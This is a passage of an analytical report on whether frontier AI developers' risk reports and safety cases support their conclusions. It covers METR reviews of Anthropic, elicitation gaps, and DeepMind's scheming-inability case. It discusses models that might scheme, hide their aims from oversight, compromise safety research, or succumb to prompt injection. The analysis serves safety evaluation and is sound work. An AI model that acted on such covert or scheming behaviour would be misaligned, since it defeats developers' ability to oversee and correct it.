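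Anthropic saw a list of the disagreements in March and drafts in April. METR then wrote two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It expected Anthropic to state clearly that one respondent had never directly answered and to restore the word "modest". In May, METR still described these changes as expected, and it recommended reading the original review. The changes would make the account of the survey more accurate, but they would leave the 0–50% range as wide as before, and METR's overall verdict is the same in both versions.

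METR could find these problems because Anthropic gave it the survey questions and let it publish, although the company had the right to veto the review. A developer that shared less might have a weaker survey that no outsider ever reads. The case shows that a rating can be probably true but poorly supported, even in a detailed report. However, one evaluator's review of a single chapter cannot show how common this is, or whether Anthropic does it more than its competitors.

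### The August rating and the factor of two

Anthropic's second risk report, published in August, covered its models as of 15 July, including Model 2, which it used internally and did not plan to release. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's summary written the day after publication, describes the risk from automated research as staying at "low", with less conviction. The rating had changed, because the February table put this risk at "very low", but the mistake is easy to make since the February report used both terms. On Model 2, Anthropic wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports", as Axios quoted it, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

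Anthropic had found at least one test on which its models could still improve. CoBench measures how often a model can identify the root cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved, excluding those that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could solve reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8%, against the 85% that Anthropic thought would indicate a full substitute for its research staff, according to thezvi. The 85% is a judgment, as the 0.6 had been in February, but this time the model was well short of it. But substantial numbers of engineers now thought that AI might fully replace junior employees within several months, which is close to what the February survey had asked about.

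The August report also contains Anthropic's updated threshold for automated AI research. In the wording that thezvi quotes, a model reaches the threshold when automation doubles the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI began to contribute. This covers acceleration short of full automation, which METR had found missing in February. Anthropic described the doubling as a "potential early warning". It was most concerned about a far larger acceleration, a self-reinforcing process equivalent to scaling up AI development between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year.

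Anthropic's public report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

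Anthropic's best guess was "not yet", so the public sentence was consistent with what it believed. But with even a small margin of error, an estimate of 1.97 could mean a true figure above or below two. The survey result had hidden uncertainty in the same way, because a cut-off at 50% reduced a range of possible beliefs to a plain "no".

METR reviewed the chapter again in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because the threshold, a doubling, is meant to be reached well before the danger.

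How close the company was depends on two uncertain numbers, the overall increase in pace and AI's share of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, estimates both. As Brinsa reports, most of the METR team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty.

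If the earlier pace is 1 and the new pace is *r*, a simple way to isolate AI's contribution is to count only its share of the increase:

pace due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (*r* − 1)

With *r* = 2 this gives 1.8, just under the threshold of 2, which it reaches at *r* = 2.25. With *r* = 3 it gives 2.6. These figures are for October, three months after the models in the risk report, and the earlier period may already have included some help from AI. They are consistent with METR's word "plausible", but do not support an unqualified "crossed" or "not crossed".

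Readers can check less of this than of the February survey. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. The November conclusions therefore rest partly on trust in METR, which said so and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

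## How often do developers' reports claim more than they show?

Nobody knows how often developers' reports claim more than they show, because no study has taken a representative sample of headline conclusions and judged whether each follows from the evidence in its report. The existing studies cover small, hand-picked sets of reports, and most assess what developers disclosed rather than whether their conclusions followed from the evidence.

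The harshest assessment is Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025), which argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain why their results indicated safety. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) checked three model reports against STREAM, a list of what outsiders need to know about chemical and biological tests. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on how much context they gave.

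Two works from 2026 are more recent but narrower. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a Norwegian research centre's reading of one system card. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce.

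| Study | Sample | Method | Weakness as a measure of overclaiming |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch, June 2025 | Reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, plus a case from Meta | One reader's critique | Selected examples, no scoring rules |
| Reed and colleagues, October 2025 | One report each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Scores against the STREAM checklist | Only well-documented reports, only chemical and biological tests |
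| Staufer and colleagues, 2025 | 20 reports from 2023–2025, 13 of them by developers | Scores of 0 to 2 on nine kinds of context | Measures thoroughness of reporting, not soundness |
| Simula, 2026 | One Anthropic card, set against four earlier ones and cards from OpenAI and Google | Comparison of documents | No count of claims |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues, 2026 | Earlier research and an index of company transparency | Argument | No systematic check of conclusions |

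The samples are biased in opposite directions. Stein-Perlman described the examples of weak elicitation as cherry-picked, whereas Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed a lot. The samples are also small. None of the three developers in the STREAM comparison stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion. Even if the three reports had been a random sample, as few as 37% of all reports could have the same gap, at 95% confidence (0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37).

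### High scores and no explanation

In its report on o3, a model from April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. Giving novices that help would have crossed OpenAI's threshold for high risk. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI thought the test was reaching saturation, and on the others it matched or clearly beat human experts. Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI never explained how it concluded from these results that o3 was still short of the threshold, or what score would have changed its mind.

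OpenAI may have had a good reason for its conclusion, since a model can answer written questions as well as an expert and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. But OpenAI didn't make that argument, so readers can't assess it, and the conclusion was unsupported whether or not it was true.

OpenAI said it ruled out dangerous hacking ability because its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level challenges. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't state what percentage would have been sufficient.

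Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. It reported results from six multiple-choice tests, but compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three tests, and its scores on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error of theirs. The comparison on a virology test favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version, in which they had to find every correct answer instead of one. Google cautioned that such knowledge isn't enough for an attack. This means a high score doesn't prove the model is dangerous, but it doesn't explain why Google thought the danger was absent.

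Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Sonnet 4 was also hard to follow. It published thresholds for many biology tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. It repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous, but a weaker model can still be dangerous. For the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had said that one set of biology questions was saturated and could no longer be used to rule out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic wrote in its Claude 4 report only that the new models were below the threshold on that set.

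The STREAM comparison suggests that some of these gaps would be easy to close. All three developers used a version of the same virology test, but Google gave confidence intervals without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Between them, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. The best-documented single tests at least partly met only 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

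Every report failed to meet the same seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, a full account of elicitation and the conditions that would falsify the conclusion. A conclusion can be sound without a sample question, but without falsification conditions nobody can tell whether any result would have led the developer to call the model dangerous. Anthropic gave a threshold for many individual tests but didn't explain how the results would combine. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, and ask them only to publish in advance an example of results that would signal more risk.

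Reed and colleagues had helped write the standard they applied, and the reports they assessed predate it. They tried to limit their bias by having two analysts score most of the tests separately and by inviting the companies to object. Only one analyst made the initial assessment of Google's report, although all three authors then reviewed it.

### How test conditions changed the scores

Google DeepMind once gave a model a single attempt at each task in its only test of AI research ability and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

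Repeated attempts can easily make this much difference. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in *k* attempts with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.15 and *k* = 8, the formula gives 0.73. Google's score was not a simple pass rate, so the formula does not reproduce how Google calculated it. Which score is more informative depends on whether the user can recognise a good answer. Every extra attempt helps a user who can, while one who can't is limited to the quality of a typical attempt. AI researchers can often run the code and keep the best version, so for research tasks the higher score is usually closer to the model's practical value.

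Stein-Perlman's review includes other, similar examples. On part of the RE-Bench research tasks, Anthropic obtained a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor. METR had already obtained 0.51 for the older version. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, which is plausible but unproven.

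When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the model's score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepted Meta's conclusion that the model had no dangerous hacking ability, but the tests Meta cited could not have established it.

The format of a test can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when each question had one correct answer. When the test's designers used their harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The designers published their recommended method after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But a reader of that report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments.

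Stein-Perlman inferred from such cases that models' reported abilities are substantially weaker than their true ones, "sometimes massively". These hand-picked cases show that large underestimates happen, but not that they are typical.

### Which complaints developers have answered

Some of the 2025 criticism is out of date. Google has since counted the best of several runs on most research problems and begun to report early warnings alongside its conclusions. In its 2026 risk reports, Anthropic named events and test results that would change some of its conclusions, the kind of statement Stein-Perlman had asked for.

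Other complaints still stand. For example, Anthropic's staff survey did not distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% one. Thezvi noted in a review of the August report that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium" risk, so the final rating is partly a matter of impression.

There is less evidence about OpenAI's recent reports. Of the five studies, only the Simula study discusses a specific OpenAI report from 2026, and it covers that report, the GPT-5.5 documentation, briefly.

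It is also unclear whether disclosure is improving overall. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Vishwarupe and colleagues see a decline, citing the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which companies averaged 40 out of 100 and there was a nine-point fall among the flagship developers. Both could be right, because the index covers companies' openness in general, while Reed and colleagues were describing model reports.

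### What is known about Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

*Audit Cards*, by Staufer and colleagues, makes the broadest comparison of companies. It scores each report 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine kinds of context, such as who ran the tests, what access they had and what assumptions they made. The average score was 0.86. The 13 reports by developers averaged about 0.80, and the seven by outside evaluators averaged just under 1.

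| Report | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 1.5 paper | 1.44 |
| Meta, Llama 3 paper | 1.11 |
| OpenAI, o1 card | 0.89 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 card | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek, V3 report | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek, R1 report | 0.22 |
| Mistral, 2023 report | 0.22 |

This is not a reliable ranking of companies, because Google's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, while the whole sample ranged from 0.22 to 1.44. All the models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

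A low score also does not mean that a developer overclaimed. A report that covers safety only briefly may omit most of the context and still contain no unsupported conclusion. Conversely, a developer that admitted it had no outside review and justified that decision would get full marks for that item. The sample includes two reports from one Chinese developer, too few to support any general statement about Chinese companies.

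The reports scored lowest on disclosing conflicts of interest and how evaluators were chosen (0.15), and on describing the evaluators' access and resources (0.35). Only three of the 20 reports covered conflicts of interest and the choice of evaluators at all, mostly for the people hired for comparison with the model. None stated when its findings would expire, for example after further training. To judge a headline conclusion, readers need to know how thoroughly the testers could look for problems and whether the results still apply to the model in use.

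There is even less evidence on xAI. Neither the STREAM comparison nor *Audit Cards* scored any of its reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that six major developers, including xAI, OpenAI and Google, scored zero on the transparency index for disclosing information about their models. This lack of disclosure makes xAI's claims hard to check, but it doesn't show whether they are exaggerated.

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the wider pattern an "evidential inversion". Researchers can usually rerun an ordinary machine-learning benchmark, but they can seldom trace how a developer concluded that a model posed low risk. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that publishing the full tests for dangerous biology could help an attacker, and they propose confidential review for such material. But they would not accept a claim that nobody can review, even in confidence, as grounds for stating that a model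 is below a threshold.

### A sevenfold increase and a "low" rating

Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) looked for another kind of overstatement, where a report includes bad results but leaves them out of its headline conclusions. In Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it found results from the UK's AI Security Institute indicating that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research. CAISS also found that the model and its safeguards had become worse at resisting prompt injection (malicious text that redirects the model) and at handling self-harm risk. It considered these regressions the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

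In its launch announcement, Anthropic described misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". This refers to an overall score from Anthropic's own automated tests, and such a score can stay almost level while one component gets much worse. Suppose a score averages 50 kinds of bad behaviour, each of which occurs in 2% of trials. If one of them rises to 14%, the average rises only to 2.24%. "Similar" would describe the average accurately but mislead someone planning to use the model for safety research.

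The ratio alone does not show how serious the change was. An increase from 0.1% to 0.7% is sevenfold, and so is one from 10% to 70%. Simula's summary gives no rates, so it is better evidence that context was missing than that the "low" assessment was false.

The self-harm example fits the criticism less well because Anthropic mentions that regression in the card's executive summary, so a customer who read only the summary would have learned of it.

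CAISS also objected to a background safeguard that reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Anthropic has since changed the safeguard to pass such requests to an Opus model, and the revised card describes it as no longer different in nature from Fable 5's other protections. Anthropic listed the change among the corrections it added to the card on 11 June, two days after publication.

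CAISS reported comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and concluded that the problem is industry-wide, though two developers are a narrow basis for that conclusion. CAISS also credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination (when a model has trained on material from its own tests). Counting visible regressions would penalise the more open company, because publishing unwelcome results gives critics more to find.

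### Ratings that Anthropic later revised

All these studies rely on published documents, so they can't detect a report that is well argued but gets its facts wrong. Anthropic disclosed such a case in August 2026. Its February report had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible" and listed its classifiers first among the protections for its stronger models. When that report was published, there was a gap in the filtering of contractors' chats on what Anthropic calls its human feedback platforms, and the gap lasted eleven months in all.

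The Next Web quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic now assesses the February risk as "low".

The company made this change without having found harm. It used a Claude model to screen everything people had typed on the platforms during the gap, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. How reassuring this is depends on how well the model spotted dangerous conversations, and The Next Web's account does not mention a check of the transcripts the model did not flag.

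The more important reason for the new rating was that, as Anthropic wrote, the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Slow discovery matters because the average number of undiscovered gaps at any moment equals the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by the average time each takes to find. If one gap appeared each year and took eleven months to find, an average of 1 × 11/12, or about 0.9, would be open at any time. Nobody knows the real rate, but a company that has just learned how slowly it finds such gaps has reason to be less confident in its other safeguards.

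The February rating was unsupported because the argument for it depended on protection that was partly missing, though the rating may still have been correct. No outsider could have spotted the problem from the report, and Anthropic could have satisfied every item in STREAM without noticing it.

The August rating for misalignment changed for a different reason. Anthropic explained in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the rating reflected "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low". thezvi disputed that the arguments supported "very low", pointing out that Anthropic had separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". The total risk can't be lower than the risk from one part of it, so the objection is right if the headline rating covers all misalignment.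 But Anthropic's main analysis covered only unintended misalignment, which the one-word rating doesn't convey.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons between the two reports. In February, it covered a model that could "significantly help" an attacker. By August, it covered a model that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. That finding might well have met the old one. The new definition may be a better guide to serious danger, but it means that "not reached" in August can't be compared directly with "not reached" in February.

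In an unusual check on the August report, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and had it look for anything the draft misrepresented or left out. The review, which took the model 24 minutes, was broadly favourable but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the section anyway, saying that some of them would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. A short review by the developer's own model can't replace an independent one, but Anthropic had little to gain by endorsing the criticism, so its agreement is fairly good evidence that the section was too reassuring.

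### Conclusions that held up, and cautious ones

Several reassuring conclusions have held up under outside review. METR agreed with both of Anthropic's 2026 ratings for automated research, though it found the argument for the first inadequate. Stein-Perlman thought Gemini's 2025 hacking results were low enough to suggest that Google's conclusion was right, even though Google gave no threshold. Meta was also right about its model, although its tests were poor.

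The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that a developer's risk rating is correct. A year without one would be 99% likely if the annual risk were 1%, and 99.99% likely if it were 0.01%. A year or two of experience can't distinguish these cases, so ratings of the most serious risks are the hardest to prove false.

Developers have also erred on the side of caution, treating a model as dangerous when they could not rule the danger out. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 because the model might have been able to help with biological weapons. "We can't rule it out" is easier to support than "it is safe", since the developer needs to show only that its evidence leaves the question open. The first statement would still have been correct if Opus 4 turned out to be harmless. Counting such statements together with reassuring ones would lower a survey's rate of overclaiming,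 even if the reassuring ones were no better supported.

In August 2026, OpenAI also paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The newsletter's headline stated that the model had crossed the "critical" threshold. This seems to overstate the danger, since Axios reported only that OpenAI could not rule out critical abilities.

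A developer can't apply the strictest label to everything, partly because strict safeguards can make a model less useful. Anthropic has positive evidence that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks, and it set the model's safeguards broadly enough to catch legitimate work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to another model, Opus 5. As a result, the company wrote, Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

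## Do safety cases keep the top claim in line with the evidence?

Safety cases are one way to keep a conclusion from going beyond its evidence. The writer has to set out every step between the test results and the top claim and record any doubts about each one. A step that the developer never worked out should then appear as an unsupported claim, whereas readers of an ordinary summary can't tell it from a step left out to save space.

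### How a safety case is built

The writer of a safety case breaks the top claim into sub-claims and keeps dividing them until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or a study of past accidents. The writer also gives an argument for why the sub-claims together establish the claim above them. Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could undermine any part of this structure, and the writer must either answer each defeater or record that it remains open.

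Suppose a developer claims that its model can't give an untrained criminal serious help in shutting down a hospital's computers, where "serious help" means at least doubling the criminal's chance of success. A small safety case for this claim might have four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has listed every stage at which the criminal would need help | Interviews with security specialists, studies of past attacks | The model may open up a route that nobody has used before |
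| The test tasks are a fair stand-in for those stages | Specialists' comparison of the tasks with real incidents | Test networks are simpler than a hospital's |
| The testers drew out the model's full ability | Repeated attempts with good tools | A criminal could spend months improving the method |
| With the model's help, untrained people did much less than twice as well | A trial with and without the model | Few people took part |

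The argument is that the model can't give the criminal serious help if the tests cover every stage where the criminal needs help and the model at its best adds little. This holds only if all four sub-claims are true. If the developer had never run the trial, the evidence cell in the last row would be empty. A similar cell would have been empty for Google's "Likely no" on whether Gemini 2.5 could substantially accelerate AI research, because Google had no dedicated test for it.

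A writer can still fill a cell with weak evidence or leave out a row. Missing rows are harder to spot than empty cells, and finding them usually takes someone who knows the subject and has no stake in the result.

### How doubt builds up along a chain

US intelligence agencies use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55% to 80%. If each of the four sub-claims is likely in this sense, and they are independent, the probability that all four hold is between

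0.55⁴ ≈ 0.09 and 0.80⁴ ≈ 0.41

So even at the top of the range, the argument is more likely than not to have a broken step. Someone who sees "likely" in every row of the table could easily conclude that the top claim is likely too. The top claim may still be true if a step fails, but the argument would not have shown it.

Sub-claims are rarely independent, and the probability that they all hold depends on how their failures overlap. Imagine 100 developers, each with a four-step argument in which every step has an 80% chance of holding, so that each step fails for 20 of them. If all four steps fail for the same 20 developers, the other 80 have a sound argument. If no developer has more than one failure, only 20 do. The probability that all four steps hold can therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80%. If each step has a 55% chance of holding, the range is zero to 55%. The whole argument can never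 be more probable than its least probable step.

In the hospital example the failures would probably overlap, since a team that misunderstood how criminals work would likely list the wrong stages and choose the wrong tasks. The chance that all four steps hold would then be higher than the one calculated by treating the steps as independent.

Overlap has the opposite effect when a developer has several arguments for the same claim and any one would be enough. Two independent arguments that each have an 80% chance of being sound give a 96% chance that at least one is (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). If both depend on the same tests and would fail together, the figure stays at 80%. To judge a safety case, a reader therefore needs to know whether the claim depends on all of its parts or any one is enough, and what the parts have in common.

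### The claims behind Anthropic's August rating

Both patterns appear in the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the chapter behind the change from "very low" to "low". Anthropic laid it out much like a safety case, with eight numbered claims leading to an overall assessment. Most of the claims deal with a particular source of risk. "Pervasive" misalignment would affect a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment in only some.

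| Source of risk | Claim about the danger | Claim about mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Expected harm is "low" | Catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Expected harm is "low" | Catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment | "Very unlikely" to exist | Catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated" |
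| Deliberately engineered misalignment | Risk is "low" | None |
| Routes to harm that the chapter doesn't analyse | "Threat modeling is sufficient" | None |

The remaining claim is that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning they probably couldn't undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving signs of it. Several of the other claims depend on this one, because finding no sign of bad aims would be weak evidence if a model could hide them well.

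Combining the claims within a row of the table helps Anthropic's case. A catastrophe from pervasive misalignment requires both that the misalignment exists and that mitigation fails, so even a modest claim about mitigation lowers the estimated risk. If the chance of a dangerous case were 1 in 50 and mitigation worked 60% of the time, the chance of harm would fall to 1 in 125. But the risks in different rows come from different sources and add up, so the total is higher than any one of them.

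The claims about mitigation also rest on chains of steps. For reversible harm from internal use of its models, Anthropic reasons in four steps: a harmful model would make repeated attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic looks, it would notice at least one, and it would then act in time. Each step takes the earlier ones as given, so their probabilities can be multiplied without assuming independence. For the result to reach even 55%, the bottom of the US range for "likely", the steps must average about 86% each (0.86⁴ ≈ 0.55), which is above the top of that range. Anthropic is not bound by the US scale, but on any scale the steps have to be considerably more certain than the conclusion.

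The heading for mitigation is also slightly stronger than one of the claims beneath it. Anthropic wrote that catastrophic harm from customers' use of the models is "unlikely compared with internal usage, and somewhat likely to be mitigated", but the heading leaves out "somewhat". That is reasonable if, as Anthropic argues, customers' use accounts for only a small part of the danger, because weaker mitigation there hardly changes the average. Readers can follow this reasoning only because the chapter gives the claims separately.

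Anthropic gives four reasons against unknown pervasive misalignment, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, the training of the models in question, and its alignment tests. Two of the reasons support the conclusion "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely", but together they support "very unlikely". A conclusion can legitimately be stronger than any single reason for it when the reasons are separate lines of evidence for the same thing.

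For illustration, suppose the probability of such misalignment was 20% before any of this evidence, or odds of 1 to 4, and each reason halves the odds. One reason lowers the probability to about 11%. Four independent reasons lower the odds to 1 to 64, a probability of about 1.5%. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that the models can hide their aims, and that none of the four reasons would then tell Anthropic anything. In that case the probability would stay at 20%, so the overall figure is

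0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 3.4%

More than half of the remaining risk now comes from the doubt about covert capabilities. No amount of further evidence of the same sort would bring the total below 2%. Anthropic listed this doubt first among the chapter's limitations, under the heading "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe".

Three METR researchers reviewed the chapter in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on the internal version of the risk report. They started before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators and had less access than the announcement described. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and METR did not change any conclusion in response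 to Anthropic's comments.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. METR had similarly agreed with the rating but doubted the argument when it reviewed the February chapter on automated research. The October agreement is a useful second opinion on Anthropic's reasoning, but reviewers who work from the developer's own document are unlikely to find a danger that the developer has overlooked.

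### A DeepMind top claim that was too broad

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend). The claim follows if two premises are true. The first is that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities, which DeepMind argued from tests on stand-in tasks.

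*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) found that the case's top claim was very broad, although DeepMind apparently meant it to cover only severe harm from misalignment. The six outside reviewers, who spent about a day a week on the case for three months, couldn't tell whether the claim included a person misusing a scheming model, or harm from simple mistakes. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the document in deciding to release Gemini or had written it only as research.

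Several of the claim's key terms had no clear meaning. DeepMind didn't define "severe harm" in the safety case, and in another paper it had described such harm as significant harm to humanity and left society to decide what counts. The reviewers had to choose their own definition: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included its tools and memory. The case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A test result that is reassuring for a research assistant may be far less reassuring for a system that can change Android or Google Search.

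The reviewers then looked for severe harm that had not required stealth, and found two cases in which a single change that had passed ordinary checks caused it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

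CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, since Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. DeepMind could reply that both events were accidents, while a scheming model would have to get a deliberately harmful change past people looking for one. That may be right, but DeepMind offered little evidence for it. One key premise is that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and DeepMind labelled its support for this "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph in which DeepMind pointed out that such oversight had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging companies. They considered this an intuitive analogy. They also found that the sources DeepMind cited as an expert consensus on situational awareness supported a weaker claim than the one it made.

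The safety case also did not include a description of what would make it invalid. This matters because the argument relies on the model lacking situational awareness, which DeepMind is likely to keep improving because it makes AI products more useful.

None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Barrett and colleagues praised the case as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model, and that explicitness let them trace the problems to particular premises. They had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing definitions may exist inside the company. DeepMind clarified the top claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft. But a decision-maker who relied on the published case would have faced the same gaps.

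### Can anyone calculate confidence in an argument?

If doubt accumulates in a predictable way, one might calculate confidence in the top claim by assigning a probability to every step. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tried this on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The case's top claim was that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and the paper defined confidence as the probability that the argument adequately supports that claim.

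The group put numbers on individual steps by adapting the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, consider one another's reasoning and revise. They used language models as the experts, which makes the process easier to repeat and inspect than a meeting of specialists. But the estimates can still be inaccurate, and models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement is little evidence that the estimates are right.

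The group also proposed appointing challengers, inside and outside the company, to find flaws in the case. Developers would then rank the doubts by how likely each is to prove justified, how much it would weaken the argument and how much work it would take to resolve. The ranking is useful even if nobody trusts the final percentage, because it directs effort to the weakest steps.

The group tried two ways of combining the estimates. One multiplies the probabilities, as in the four-step example. The other adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives the lowest confidence possible however the steps depend on one another. For a fragment with seven components, the two methods agree closely on how certain each component must be to give 95% confidence overall:

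0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.3% and 100% − 5%/7 ≈ 99.3%

If a full safety case had 50 components, each would need to be about 99.9% certain just to keep the chance that the argument was unsound to 1 in 20, which is still a lot of doubt where a catastrophe is possible. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anyone could reach such confidence in judgments about uncertain future events. They cautioned that the result applies to chains of independent claims, and that separate arguments for the same claim could provide more confidence in it.

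Developers can also make the top claim more modest. It is very hard to support a claim that a system poses no cyber risk. The same evidence may justify more confidence in a claim that the probability of damage above a stated sum is no more than a stated percentage, because that claim allows for some risk. The weaker claim is also more useful to someone deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

There are strong reasons to distrust the calculated confidence figure itself. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the methods safety researchers had proposed. They found that the inventors seldom tested their methods with experiments or historical records, and usually offered a single example in which the answer looked sensible. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods could give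 implausible answers in other cases, and concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

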